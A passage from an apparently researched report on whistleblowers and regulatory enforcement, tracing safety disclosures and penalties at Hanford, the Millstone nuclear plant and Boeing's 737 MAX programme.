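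The *Hanford Federal Facility Agreement and Consent Order* (2026), between the Washington State Department of Ecology, EPA and the Department of Energy, is a compliance agreement and not a court order, despite its title. It has an article on stipulated penalties, which the parties agree in advance, and others on disputes and enforceability. It was stronger than the agreements at Rocky Flats, where the Department of Energy had refused to accept fines for continuing violations. When the state asked before the signing whether the terms could be enforced, the Justice Department replied in *Enforceability of Hanford Agreement Under CERCLA Section 310* (1989) that the agreement was binding and enforceable.

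The negotiators reached a deal partly because they badly underestimated the cost. Michael Lawrence, the Energy Department's manager at Hanford, agreed to request funding for a waste treatment plant the state demanded. His team estimated that the cleanup would cost $500 million a year for three years. In an account published by the National Park Service (2023), his deputy for administration, Bob Rosselli, later called the figure "a complete pipe dream" and thought the Department would probably not have let them sign if it had known the real cost. By 2015 the treatment plant alone was a $12.2 billion project, about eight times the estimate for the whole cleanup.

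The Department then missed deadlines for dealing with the tank waste, and in 2008 the state sued. The case led to an October 2010 consent decree that let a federal judge enforce the tank-waste deadlines. The state and the Department have since changed those deadlines too. In the latest major renegotiation, the three agencies revised the agreement and the decree, and the court approved the changes. The Columbia Basin Bulletin reported that the Department now had until the end of 2025 to decide where to grout waste (mix it into a cement-like solid). The agencies last amended the Tri-Party Agreement on 27 March 2026, almost 37 years after they signed it.

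Courts have limited power over the schedule. John Price, interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *An Expensive, Long-term Challenge*, explained that the state can get a court to order the Department to do the work, but no court can order Congress to pay for it.

The agreement also entitles the state to data about the site. In 2020 the state fined the Energy Department $1.065 million for restricting access to that data, and the two later settled, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A regulator that has trouble getting basic documents is unlikely to learn about problems that a contractor wants to hide.

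### Casey Ruud and the plutonium plants

Casey Ruud was an auditor for Rockwell, which ran both Hanford and Rocky Flats in the mid-1980s. In 1986 he advised his superiors to shut two plants that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel and turned it into metal for weapons. His audits found unauthorised shipments of nuclear material and improper storage, among other failures. Rockwell kept the findings to itself, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Breach Closes A-Plant at Hanford*, the Energy Department learned of them only after somebody leaked them to the Seattle Times. The plants closed within days of the newspaper's stories.

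Accounts differ on who leaked the audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarnished Nuclear Image Dismays Hanford Workers* reported that Ruud said at the time that someone else had leaked them and that he commented only after they were public. The Seattle Times' *Whistle-Blower Becomes Watchdog* (1994) reported that Ruud gave the paper his information after his managers ignored him. The later account is more likely right, since the newspaper should know its own source and Ruud had good reason to deny a leak while he was working at Hanford.

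Some local people thought the audits should have stayed private. A member of the area's Industrial Development Council said that internal audits were for management, which was supposed to take care of the problems, and he called people who disclosed them "stool pigeons". But Ruud had twice called for closing the plants, and management had kept them open.

An Energy Department team then reviewed Ruud's work and found his two key audits accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DOE Delays Restart of Plutonium Production*. The team also warned that outdated diagrams at the plants could lead to mistakes and possibly a nuclear accident, but concluded that operations there had not threatened public safety. Lawrence kept the plants closed into the following year. Rockwell fired three middle managers, demoted a plant manager and his assistant, and reassigned a sixth person. These managers suffered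 more than any did in the Rocky Flats criminal case, although their punishment came from their employer.

The evidence that disclosure made a difference is stronger here than in any other Hanford case. The company had the findings and had not acted on them, the regulator did not have them, and the plants closed almost as soon as the regulator and the public learned of them. The Spokesman-Review also credits Ruud and a geophysicist named Brodeur, who reported leaking tanks, with helping to start investigations that shut Hanford's bomb factories and led to Rockwell and Westinghouse losing their contracts. That broader claim is harder to establish because Hanford would have faced more scrutiny in 1986 anyway, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April.

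Ruud's own case took much longer. The Labor Department docketed his retaliation complaint against Westinghouse, Rockwell's successor at Hanford, in 1988. In November 1997, the department's *Decision and Order of Remand* sent the case back for further proceedings. By then he had worked at the site for a state agency, and the Energy Department had hired him in 1994 to oversee the contractor in charge of the waste tanks.

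### Walter Tamosaitis and the treatment plant

The Waste Treatment Plant, which the state had demanded in 1989, is meant to turn the tank waste into glass for permanent disposal. Bechtel began building it in 2001, with the engineering firm URS as its subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis of URS managed research and technology for the project.

At a managers' meeting on 1 July 2010, Tamosaitis questioned whether the plant's vessels would mix the waste adequately, and whether the project had good technical grounds for treating its mixing problems as solved. The next day managers removed him from the project. On 16 July he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Department on its weapons sites. The Board can investigate and demand reports but cannot regulate the Department or order repairs, as GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need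 Strengthening* (2016) explains.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. Its *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, issued on 9 June 2011, called the project's safety culture flawed and blamed both the Department of Energy and the contractors. Several witnesses testified that raising a safety issue that might add cost or delay would damage a person's career. Employees did not trust the Department's local employee concerns programme, and one expert believed that the people running it would "bury issues". Tamosaitis was by then sitting in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, and many colleagues saw this as a warning.

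An earlier Energy Department review had found that most staff did not share these fears. But managers had escorted the staff to their interviews, which the Board thought would discourage them from speaking freely.

The Board also gave two examples of technical information that had not reached the people who needed it. In July 2009 a Bechtel study found that airborne radioactive particles at Hanford would settle at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second, but the project's safety calculations used 1.0. Slower-settling particles stay in the air longer and can travel further, so the higher figure made an accident look less dangerous to people outside the site. Two senior Department officials testified that nobody had shown them the study. The Department learned the right range only after its nuclear safety chief hired a consultant in the autumn of 2010.

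The second example concerned criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. An August 2010 report showed that some plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than the 10 microns assumed in the safety analysis. The project did nothing with the report until February 2011. It then tentatively concluded that it might no longer be able to rule out criticality in the plant, and the contractor running the waste tanks halted work on the affected tanks.

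Neither example came from Tamosaitis's letter. The Board found that the project was already tracking the specific technical problems he raised. But his dispute with his managers was partly about whether they could close those problems, and his letter led the Board to investigate how they treated people who objected. The Board did not rule on whether URS had retaliated against him.

### Repairs at the plant

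The Energy Secretary accepted the Board's recommendations on 30 June 2011 that he take charge of correcting the safety culture, check whether other sites had similar problems and review Tamosaitis's treatment. According to the ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019), the Board closed the matter on 30 July 2019, saying the Department had adequately addressed the underlying causes.

The surveys taken in between give little reason for confidence. From 2012 to 2014, between 63 and 74 per cent of respondents to the contractor's surveys agreed that they could raise concerns without fear of consequences, which the contractor called a good result. An independent review in 2014 got slightly higher figures on a similar question, 72 to 80 per cent, but marked the subject as in need of attention. The next year the Department accidentally reversed the meaning of the question, so its reviewers had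 to convert the earlier scores to compare the two years. GAO found that some contractors' surveys elsewhere had response rates as low as about 5 per cent.

Tom Carpenter, a supporter of Tamosaitis who runs the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, told Common Dreams (2015) that Tamosaitis's concerns led the Department to abandon a "dangerously defective design". ENR, a construction magazine, reported that Tamosaitis convinced federal officials that the plant had major flaws and that work on it halted in 2012. He may well have hastened that decision, but the Department already had reasons to reconsider the design because the Board had raised concerns about it in 2009, before he wrote to the Board. The halt did not end the project, since the Justice Department described construction as continuing in 2016.

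### Who paid, and for what

URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013. A federal court dismissed his suit over his treatment, an appeals court revived it in November 2014, and he settled for $4.1 million on 12 August 2015, less than a year before trial. GAO confirms the sum and notes that the contractor admitted no wrongdoing. AECOM, which had bought URS, told ENR that it had settled to avoid the cost of litigation and strongly disagreed that it had retaliated.

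Meanwhile, he had joined a much larger case. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Gift Economy* (2016) reports that he and two other former insiders, Donna Busche and Gary Brunson, brought a qui tam suit against Bechtel and URS on 4 February 2013. The US attorney's announcement gives the filing date as February 2012, which appears to be an error, because the case has a 2013 number and the same announcement describes an investigation of just over three and a half years ending in November 2016.

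The companies agreed to pay $125 million to settle the lawsuit, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly Mischarging Costs* (2016). The government alleged that some of the materials and services they had billed as nuclear-grade, including piping and waste vessels, did not meet that standard. It also alleged that Bechtel had spent federal money on lobbying. According to the Department's *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million Resolving Alleged False Claims*, this included paying lobbyists to play down the Safety Board's 2009 concerns to members of Congress. The companies denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on their liability.

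That sum is almost seven times Rockwell's fine at Rocky Flats. The three insiders have a stronger claim to credit than Stone did, because they brought the allegations themselves. At the usual share, they could expect $19 million to $31 million between them. But the False Claims Act punishes false billing, so it covers safety only when a company charges for safety work it has not done. The Justice Department announced no repairs or monitor as part of the deal.

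The deal also did not stop improper billing at the plant. In September 2020 Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay another $57.75 million, after four more employees reported that the project was charging the government for idle time. The companies admitted that the overcharging ran from 2009 to 2019 and continued for years after they knew they were under investigation. According to the Department of Justice's *Bechtel & Aecom, U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) Contractors, Agree to Pay*, they also had to pay for an independent monitor for three years and help investigate individual managers. This settlement was less than half the size of the first but had much stricter terms. However, the monitor's job was to check labour charges, not whether employees could safely object to a design. The four employees received $13.75 million, about 24 per cent of the total.

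### Part 708 and how rarely the Department used it

Since April 1992, the Energy Department has had its own rule to protect contractors' employees, known as Part 708 after its place in the federal regulations. The rule covers disclosures to the Department, the employer and certain others about substantial violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to health or safety, and fraud or gross mismanagement.

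An employee must first show that, more likely than not, they made a protected disclosure and it contributed to the retaliation. Timing can be enough to show that the disclosure contributed, if the manager knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The contractor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. If the contractor fails, the Department can order it to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and costs.

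These rules of proof favour the employee, but the procedure can be very slow. Barbara Nabb, who worked at Rocky Flats, refused to relabel 29 drums of wet waste as dry. She completed her complaint in January 1995. Four years later the Department of Energy's inspector general recommended rejecting it, but a hearing officer decided in her favour in August 1999 in the Department's *Initial Agency Decision* (1999).

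GAO examined 87 complaints filed under the rule at ten sites between 2009 and 2014. In a sample of 30 complaints, 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had written 26 of the contractors' replies. The Department generally reimbursed contractors for their legal fees and settlements, but not for the cost of defending a case after losing it. An employee had only 90 days to complain and, even after winning, could not force the Department to carry out its own order. In 1998 a federal judge called the rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation" and dismissed a whistleblower's suit to collect a $300,000 award.

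The Department can also fine a contractor for retaliating. In the 20 years before GAO's review, it issued one warning letter for retaliation, in 2004, and two violation notices, in 2005 and 2008. Both notices treated retaliation over nuclear safety as a safety violation, but in 2013 the Department decided that it had never had the authority to do so.

Two notices in 20 years could reflect rare retaliation rather than leniency, but the Department could not know how often contractors retaliated. Its enforcement office did not routinely collect Labor Department rulings, was unaware of cases in the courts, and often never heard about cases that settled. GAO also found that after a contractor settled with an employee, the Department had no way to make sure the contractor repaired the hazard the employee had reported, so a whistleblower could receive a large payment while the hazard remained.

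Employees at some sites had learned not to raise concerns. One contractor used a freedom of information request to get records of an employee's dealings with the Department's concerns programme, then warned its workforce at a meeting not to use the programme. Reports from that contractor's employees fell sharply. The programme's manager told GAO that, given what he knew, he would not use it himself.

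Since January 2017 the Department has had clear authority to fine contractors for retaliating against employees who raise nuclear safety concerns, and its enforcement office must now review Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter. GAO also recommended regular independent checks on whether employees feel able to speak up, but it still lists that recommendation as only partly addressed.

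A better rule may not be enough, because Day concludes that whether legal rights to raise concerns work in practice depends on what happens inside each organisation. She describes a night in July 2007 when three Hanford workers tried repeatedly to restart a pump that was moving tank waste. Their manager told them to restart it by hand, contrary to standard procedure. The workers had the authority to stop the job, but they followed the instruction, and the line burst and spilled 85 gallons of high-level waste.

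### Mediation through the Hanford Concerns Council

Hanford employees can also take a dispute to the Hanford Concerns Council, which uses mediation to help the two sides reach an agreement and does not decide who was right. When Day wrote, the council's chair was Jon Brock, an emeritus professor of public affairs at the University of Washington.

Mediation is attractive to an employee who wants to keep working at the site, because other routes can take years. Tamosaitis waited five years for his settlement and Nabb more than four for a ruling. But mediation produces no finding of retaliation, and the Energy Department's enforcement staff told GAO that they could act only when an official decision or the contractor's own report had established retaliation. The employee may therefore get a fair result while the contractor avoids any penalty. For safety, it matters more whether the contractor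 also agrees to fix the hazard and whether anyone checks that it has.

### What the agreement and the disclosures each achieved

| Outcome | Tri-Party Agreement | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Money | State penalty of $1.065 million over access to data | $182.75 million from contractors in two fraud settlements |
| Personal liability | None, since it binds agencies | Rockwell fired three managers and demoted two |
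| Remediation | A cleanup schedule for the whole site, with court enforcement for tank waste | Two plutonium plants closed; a federal programme to correct the treatment plant's safety culture |
| Public knowledge | Public deadlines, with consultation on major changes | Ruud's audits and the Safety Board's findings |

No whistleblower could have produced the cleanup schedule, which covers decades of work and gave the state a legal basis for taking the Energy Department to court. The EPA never had such a basis at Rocky Flats. Repeated delays have weakened the schedule, but without the agreement the state would have had far fewer deadlines to enforce.

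The cleanup agreement did little to reveal what contractors were hiding. It sets dates for building and running the treatment plant, but a contractor can appear to be on schedule while using substandard parts or setting aside an unfavorable study. Insiders disclosed these problems, and their lawsuits brought in most of the money recovered.

Deadlines may even make such concealment more likely. The Safety Board found that managers discouraged technical dissent especially when it threatened the schedule or the budget. It did not blame the Tri-Party Agreement for this, and large construction projects are usually under pressure to finish on time anyway. But the state and the Energy Department signed their consent decree on tank waste in October 2010, less than four months after Tamosaitis lost his post for questioning whether the plant meant to treat that waste would work. If a regulator enforces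 deadlines but does not protect the people who report bad news, managers have a reason to silence them.

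## Millstone: a nuclear plant ordered to fix how it treated employees' concerns

The Millstone Nuclear Power Station stands on Long Island Sound in Waterford, Connecticut. In the 1990s a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities ran three reactors there and sold the electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors, regulated the plant. Unlike the Energy Department at Rocky Flats and Hanford, the NRC does not own the plants it oversees, and it can keep a reactor shut until the operator meets its conditions.

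In October 1996 the NRC used this power to make the company change how it treated employees who reported safety problems. George Galatis, an engineer, had complained about how the plant handled used fuel, and the inquiries that followed found much wider failures. Enforcement became far tougher after he came forward, although the NRC eventually rejected his main legal claim.

### The hazard in the fuel pool

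Operators periodically shut a reactor down to replace some of its fuel. Used fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so workers keep it under water in a spent-fuel pool, where pumps and heat exchangers carry the heat away. The heat drops quickly in the first days after shutdown, so the heat load on the pool depends on how much fuel workers move and how long they wait before moving it.

The safety analysis for Millstone's Unit 1 covered two cases. In the normal case, workers moved a third of the reactor core 150 hours after shutdown. In the abnormal case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool's cooling system needed help from a second system that normally cooled the shut-down reactor. According to the violation notice eventually issued, NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), the company began moving the whole core before 250 hours in ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991, and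 before 150 hours in seven of those.

*Nuclear Warriors*, Time's cover story of 4 March 1996, reports that Galatis found plant logs showing fuel being moved as early as 65 hours after shutdown. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* puts the cost of replacement electricity during a shutdown at $500,000 a day, so waiting 250 hours instead of 65 would have cost almost $4 million each time.

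The NRC concluded that the pool never exceeded its design temperature of 150°F (66°C), because the two cooling systems together could always remove enough heat. But in most of these refuellings, the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove. The plant was depending on the second system, and from 1980 to 1991 its operators connected the two without a written procedure. Nobody had analysed whether this arrangement would be adequate for fuel that hot.

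### Two years of internal reports

Galatis found the problem in March 1992, when he was ordering a part for one of the pool's heat exchangers and needed to know the heat load. The safety report had no calculation for what the plant was actually doing. He worked out that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool analysed for 8 million. In June he wrote a memo calling this a licence violation. Time reports that the company did not act on the memo for three months, until he filed an internal violation form and George Betancourt, a colleague with long experience of spent fuel, wrote in his support.

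The company responded with a series of studies, and two outside consulting firms agreed with Galatis. Managers then brought in a retired NRC official, Jim Partlow, who questioned Galatis about his motives for four hours before the technical reports persuaded him too. In March 1994 Partlow scolded the company for its slowness and suggested rewarding Galatis for working within the system. Managers also set up two task forces. The plant agreed to move the core in stages that spring, but Time found that it did not modify the cooling system.

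Eric DeBarba, the vice president responsible, thought the consultants' calculations were too cautious. He argued that the pool had never boiled and that there would be plenty of time to act if it came close. The NRC's later finding on the pool's temperature gives his view some support. But NRC rules required the company to evaluate such a change before making it, and uneventful refuellings could not replace that evaluation.

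In October 1993 the company told the NRC that the pool might have been operating outside its design limits. It described a hypothetical refuelling in which workers started after 150 hours, but it left out at least seven real ones in which they had started sooner. The NRC relied on this information when it issued a "non-cited violation", which carried no penalty, in April 1994.

The NRC reissued it in 1999 as a formal citation. The agency had only the company's account in 1994, and it wrote that stronger action would have been warranted then had it known the full extent of the practice and the company's "careless disregard" of the rules. It learned the fuller facts from an investigation it opened on 6 May 1994. Galatis had first reported to the agency in April, so he probably prompted the investigation, though the violation notice does not mention him.

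### The regulator's own failure

The NRC calls a safety complaint from a plant worker or a member of the public an allegation. A coordinator logs it, technical staff or inspectors examine the hazard, and the agency's Office of Investigations looks into suspected wrongdoing. The process depends on keeping the person's identity confidential. In the Millstone case, Galatis waited months after his first report, then sent a letter describing 16 problems. An investigator contacted him four months later. Time reported that the investigator also discussed his charges with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called "inadvertent".

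Galatis said that managers lowered his performance rating and sent his personnel file to the company's lawyers, and that colleagues fell silent when he walked into meetings. DeBarba told Time he was unaware of any harassment.

By July 1995 the company had accepted that it needed a licence amendment before it could move another full core. Galatis helped write the application, which included the cooling improvements he had wanted for three years, then petitioned the NRC on 21 August to reject it and suspend the plant's licence. We the People, a group that supported nuclear whistleblowers, joined the petition. A federal official told The Christian Science Monitor that this might be the first time a utility employee had asked the government to close the plant he helped oversee (*Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*). The NRC granted the amendment in November anyway, and the plant began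 moving fuel the next morning.

The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had meanwhile examined how the practice went unchallenged for so long. An NRC index lists his December 1995 report as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*, and a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman from the NRC (1995) summarises the findings. Regional staff knew that Millstone moved its whole core but said they had not realised that this differed from the normal case in the safety analysis. Headquarters staff missed opportunities to check. The inspector general found no evidence that the NRC had conspired with the company to hide anything.

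Gejdenson (1996), the local congressman, cited another of the report's findings, that inspectors stationed at the plant often assumed full-core moves were allowed because they had seen them at other plants. The acting inspector general told Time that the agency had "completely failed".

Part of what Galatis disclosed was never secret. The company had told NRC staff in June 1988 that it routinely moved the whole core, but nobody at the agency had compared this practice with the plant's safety analysis. Galatis revealed hidden evidence of the kind the simple bargaining model assumes, namely the dates and times of the early fuel movements, and also got the NRC to examine a practice it already knew about. When NRC staff reviewed other plants, they found that nine sites with 15 reactors needed to change either their practices or the analysis behind their licences.

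### The shutdowns

| Unit | Shut down | Immediate reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 November 1995 | Planned refuelling | Never restarted; the company announced its permanent closure in July 1998 |
| 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system | Restarted in 1999 |
| 3 | 30 March 1996 | Valves meant to seal the containment building did not meet NRC requirements | Restarted in July 1998 |

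*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a briefing from the NRC's senior staff official to its commissioners, gives the dates and reasons for the shutdowns. The company shut Units 2 and 3 over faults unrelated to the fuel pool, so Galatis did not directly cause those shutdowns. But in December 1995 the NRC had required the company to explain, before restarting Unit 1, how it would follow its licence and safety documents in future. The company's analysis of the errors at Unit 1 then suggested that the other two units might have similar ones. According to Time, 100 engineers found more than 5,000 items to deal with before the plant could return to service.

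In its final ruling on Galatis's petition, *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999), the NRC acknowledged that following up his issues had led "in part" to the discovery of these wider problems. It also decided that routinely moving the full core was not a violation. The safety analysis described full-core moves as "abnormal", but the NRC did not read this as a promise to make them rarely, and it encouraged them as a way to reduce other risks during shutdown. The agency cited the company for moving fuel too early, for the unapproved cooling arrangement and for twice giving it incomplete information.

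National publicity came too late to explain the first steps. When Time ran its cover story, Unit 1 had been shut for four months, and the NRC had put all three units on its watch list of troubled plants in January 1996. But New England newspapers had started covering Millstone in August 1995, and members of Congress were already asking questions. In June 1996 the NRC moved Millstone to a stricter category of the list, which meant no unit could restart without a decision by the commissioners.

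### The October 1996 order

The NRC's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids reactor operators and their contractors to punish workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC can fine a company that breaks it. Workers who want their jobs or lost pay back must go to the Department of Labor.

The NRC had fined Northeast three times since 1993 for retaliating against employees, according to NRC's *EA-96-034* (1997), yet the problem persisted. A review group that examined ten years of Millstone cases reported in September 1996 that the agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant. Employees believed that managers who retaliated were not properly disciplined. The company had reason to know about these problems, because its own studies had reached similar conclusions since 1991. They commonly found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns.

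Millstone already had an employee concerns programme during those years, with three or four full-time staff. The company concluded in a January 1996 study that a lack of support from executives had undermined the programme.

On 24 October 1996, NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996) barred the company from restarting any unit until it had a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to hire an outside overseer, subject to the NRC's approval, whose team had not been directly involved in the activities under review. The team would have free access to the site and report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. If an employee was unwilling to take a safety concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC.

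The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job in 1997. Like the corporate monitors the Justice Department uses, the firm worked under a contract with the company it was watching. The hope of more work could have tempted it to write favorable reports, so the contract barred the firm from working at any Northeast Utilities facility for 12 months after the order ended (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*).

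### How the company rebuilt internal reporting

A task force of volunteers from staff, contractors and the union designed the company's plan, which had more than 130 action items. By April 1998 the employee concerns programme had about 25 people. Callan describes how it handled a case. A trained interviewer wrote down the concern, checked the wording with the employee and tried to resolve it informally or by mediation with the supervisor, while keeping the employee's name confidential. If that failed, the staff classified the concern and recommended how to resolve it. An investigator then determined whether the concern was justified and kept the employee informed.

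The company also set up a panel of about 16 employees, which monitored the programme and reported directly to the head of the nuclear business. A new Executive Review Board examined every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal before it took effect, to make sure it was not retaliation. The board also reviewed most layoffs of contract workers. Reviewing these actions in advance was probably the most useful change for anyone deciding whether to speak up, because a legal remedy comes only after the harm, often years later.

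Little Harbor measured progress against 12 attributes of an ideal safety culture. It conducted structured interviews with employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, watched daily work at the site and audited the company's programmes. It used the results to judge whether the company had met four criteria the company had set for restart.

NRC staff had their own tests. Employees had to know about the concerns programme and its purpose. The programme had to handle cases promptly and confidentially, give priority to the most serious hazards and tell people the outcome. No open concern could involve a fault that needed fixing before restart. The tests of the wider culture required the company to train its managers, show that employees understood the policy against retaliation and have a plan for keeping up the improvements once the reactor was running. An NRC team also evaluated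 the company and Little Harbor in December 1997 and January 1998.

Little Harbor judged the company ready in April 1998, and NRC staff agreed. The commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 on 15 June. The NRC lifted the oversight order the following March (NRC, 1999).

The evidence that the fix worked is fairly good for the period it covers. Travers cites positive employee surveys, a favourable outside assessment and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC in late 1998. The fall alone would be weak evidence, because employees may also stop reporting concerns when they are afraid, as apparently happened at one Energy Department site. The surveys make that explanation less likely at Millstone. In the summer of 1997, months after the new programme began, a possible case of retaliation emerged in the team that looked after motor-operated valves, but NRC staff thought the company handled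 it promptly and thoroughly.

Two years of data cannot show whether the change lasted. At the end, the company also wanted to keep Little Harbor as a consultant, and the NRC's staff did not object to removing a safeguard, the 12-month bar on such work. Some local residents wanted the firm to stay, but dropping the bar showed future overseers that favorable reports might bring them more work.

The new programme had more staff, better support from executives, outside scrutiny and a review of punishments before they were imposed. The company also could not restart its reactors until the programme worked. These changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from Millstone which one mattered most. Statistical studies of internal hotlines are better suited to that question. The answer also matters for the internal channels that some AI companies must now provide by law.

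### Fines, guilty pleas and managers

In December 1997 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $2.1 million, the largest it had ever proposed, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison*. The company said it would pay. The penalty included $1 million for failing to correct known problems, $500,000 for poor engineering, $500,000 for breaches of technical requirements and $100,000 for weak quality assurance. The NRC said the penalty might have been higher if all three units had not been shut for so long.

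The NRC did not fine the company for the fuel movements that Galatis had reported. Most of those violations were more than five years old when the agency cited them in May 1999, which was too old for a fine. The agency said it would have waived the fine anyway, because the company had already paid for the same underlying failures and had replaced almost its entire management.

The largest penalty came in a criminal case. According to the NRC, the company pleaded guilty on 27 September 1999 to 19 violations of the Atomic Energy Act and six of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $10 million in fines and other compensation, including $1 million to endow a chair in business ethics at the University of Connecticut. Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* reports that the company admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operating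 licences and discharging pollutants, including the chemical hydrazine, into Long Island Sound. Grist reports that complaints from plant workers and consumer groups led to the federal investigation.

Together the civil penalty and the plea cost $12.1 million. Christianity Today, citing a follow-up report in Time, puts the repairs to the three reactors at $1 billion or more, over 80 times as much. For a company like this, the prospect of idle reactors is a much stronger reason to cooperate than any fine the NRC was likely to impose.

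Managers received only light official penalties. Lawyers reviewing three retaliation cases for the NRC found adequate grounds to conclude that discrimination had occurred in two, but advised against enforcement because the ordered changes seemed to have worked. In April 1999 the agency did act against the company and a former vice president over discrimination against three employees. In all, five managers received a notice of violation or a letter of reprimand, and the NRC (2000) later withdrew one of the letters. Shareholders who had sued over the management of the nuclear programme achieved more. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) reports that the insurers of the company's trustees and officers would pay it $25 million, less legal fees, and that the company would change how it was governed.

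### Mediation and confirmatory orders

Since 2004 the NRC has also offered mediation in retaliation cases, at two stages. At the first, before the agency investigates, the employee and the employer can try to settle through a mediator. If they settle, the NRC checks that the terms leave the employee free to report safety concerns, and it normally does not investigate the retaliation claim.

If the NRC investigates and finds an apparent violation, the company can ask for mediation with the NRC. The employee is not a party to those talks. The NRC writes any agreement into a confirmatory order, which is as binding as an order it imposes. The company typically promises training, surveys or outside reviews, and the NRC reduces or drops the fine in return. A confirmatory order is similar to a consent decree, except that a regulator issues it instead of a judge.

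Millstone offers a rough test of this approach, because the company received ordinary fines, an imposed order and a confirmatory order within a few years. The three early fines for retaliation did not lead to lasting improvement. In the confirmatory order of August 1996, the company agreed to pay for an independent check of its efforts to fix design and management problems (NRC, 1996). That order was about as demanding as the one the NRC imposed two months later on employees' concerns. Both orders required the company to satisfy the NRC before it could restart a reactor. The company's consent in August does not seem to have weakened the terms.

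But the company gave that consent while all three of its reactors were shut. A company whose plant is still running has much less to lose if mediation fails, so the NRC will probably get less from it. Comparing how often retaliation complaints recur after confirmatory orders and after fines would help settle the matter, though the comparison could make mediation look more effective than it is if the companies that choose it are already more willing to change.

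Such a comparison would also leave out the fact that early mediation produces no official finding, a drawback also seen at Hanford. The NRC's review group worked out what was wrong at Millstone by studying many cases together, including investigations and Labor Department actions going back to 1985. Without such a record, a site with a serious problem could appear to have only a few private disputes.

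In spring 1996, with the plant shut and many of his concerns confirmed, Galatis told Time that he would not come forward again. Later that year he settled his dispute with the company privately, accepting a severance deal and leaving. He then enrolled at a theological seminary to train as a pastor.

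## Boeing: disclosures made while a settlement was in force

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and the same day agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The charge concerned the 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. While the agreement was in force, Boeing employees reported false build records, missing paperwork and badly fitted fuselage sections. Their reports could therefore show whether Boeing was keeping to the agreement.

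In May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. Four months earlier a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, and that accident probably contributed more to the finding than any employee did. The employees' reports helped prosecutors show what Boeing had known.

### The deception Boeing admitted

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the model it replaced, and in a sharp, high-speed turn they made its nose pitch up. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the plane unless Boeing corrected the problem. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically.

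Two FAA groups had to approve the plane. One judged whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" would have required time in a full-flight simulator, which would have made the plane less attractive to airlines.

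Boeing accepted the following account in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. In June 2015, Boeing staff told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, so that it covered nearly all of the plane's speeds, including those around take-off and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but did not tell the Evaluation Group, which provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

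That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. Neither man corrected the Evaluation Group's mistake. A week later the chief pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the plane, and he repeated the request in January 2017. It agreed, so the manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not mention the system.

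The Evaluation Group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157, and the United States grounded the MAX three days later.

No insider had warned the Evaluation Group, although several people at Boeing and another part of the FAA knew about the change. As with the fuel movements at Millstone, the regulator had some of the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it.

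### What the 2021 agreement required

Boeing agreed to pay $2.5136 billion, most of which was compensation.

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines that lost money while the MAX was grounded | $1.77 billion | 70 per cent |
| Relatives of the people killed | $500 million | 20 per cent |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10 per cent |

The $1.77 billion included anything Boeing had already paid the airlines for the same losses, so the company owed less than that in new money. The relatives' fund came to about $1.4 million for each person killed.

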